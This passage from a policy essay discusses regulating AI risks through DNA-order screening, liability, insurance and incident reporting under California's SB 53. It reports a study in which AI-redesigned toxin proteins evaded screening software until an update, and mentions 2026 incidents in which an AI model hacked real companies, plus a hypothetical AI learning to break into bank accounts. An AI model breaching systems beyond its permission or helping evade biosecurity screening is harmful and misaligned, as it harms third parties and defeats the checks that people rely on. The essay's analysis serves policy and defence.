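Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order against known dangerous sequences. Goemans and colleagues note that the US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening. A buyer without federal funding can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so a rule requiring all suppliers to screen would be much stronger.

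Screening also has to keep up with the technology. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins. Many of the new versions got past the screening software because their sequences were too different from the originals. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. So a rule that names a harm without mentioning AI may still need revision when AI improves.

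### What these rules can and can't do under any architecture

All of these tools could apply to the four imagined systems that were hard to fit into the legal definitions of a model. A court can order compensation for a patient whom the robot controller drops, whether or not motor commands count as "general" output. If the apprentice learns, on its owner's machine, how to get into other people's bank accounts, a bank can block it without knowing how it learned. A legislature could therefore adopt these rules now and keep most of them if the technology changes.

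Liability rules would still be a poor defence against the worst cases. Suppose the developer of the small efficient learner has $20 million, and there is a 1% chance that its model will cause $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer can lose no more than its $20 million, so its expected loss is only $200,000. Liability therefore gives it a five-hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. Compulsory insurance would help if an insurer could estimate the risk and was willing to cover it, but compensation could not undo deaths from an engineered disease.

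Such a disease might also be impossible to trace to a model. Weeks could pass before doctors recognized the outbreak, and by then the person responsible could have deleted the model that helped. A reporting duty would have no effect, because the developer wouldn't know it had anything to report. DNA screening could still have stopped the attack, since it doesn't depend on linking the order to an AI system.

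Defenders of these rules can reply that the rules provide information and time for writing more specific ones. Ziosi and colleagues find this reasoning in SB 53, and they want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Events in the summer of 2026 support this argument. One disclosure by OpenAI led Anthropic to find three incidents within three days, and Anthropic then found a fourth while preparing for an outside review. Anthropic has since set requirements for the partners that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* also describes the wider questions such cases raise about liability, disclosure and containment.

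This information is most useful when small failures come before large ones, as they did here. Collecting it would require the law to cover near misses as well as catastrophes. American aviation has collected reports of near misses since 1976 through a confidential system run by NASA. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, which gives them a reason to reveal mistakes nobody else has noticed. California already keeps incident reports out of its public records, so it could offer AI developers something similar.

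Starting January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual, anonymized summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the current definitions, the first summary could leave out all of the 2026 break-ins.
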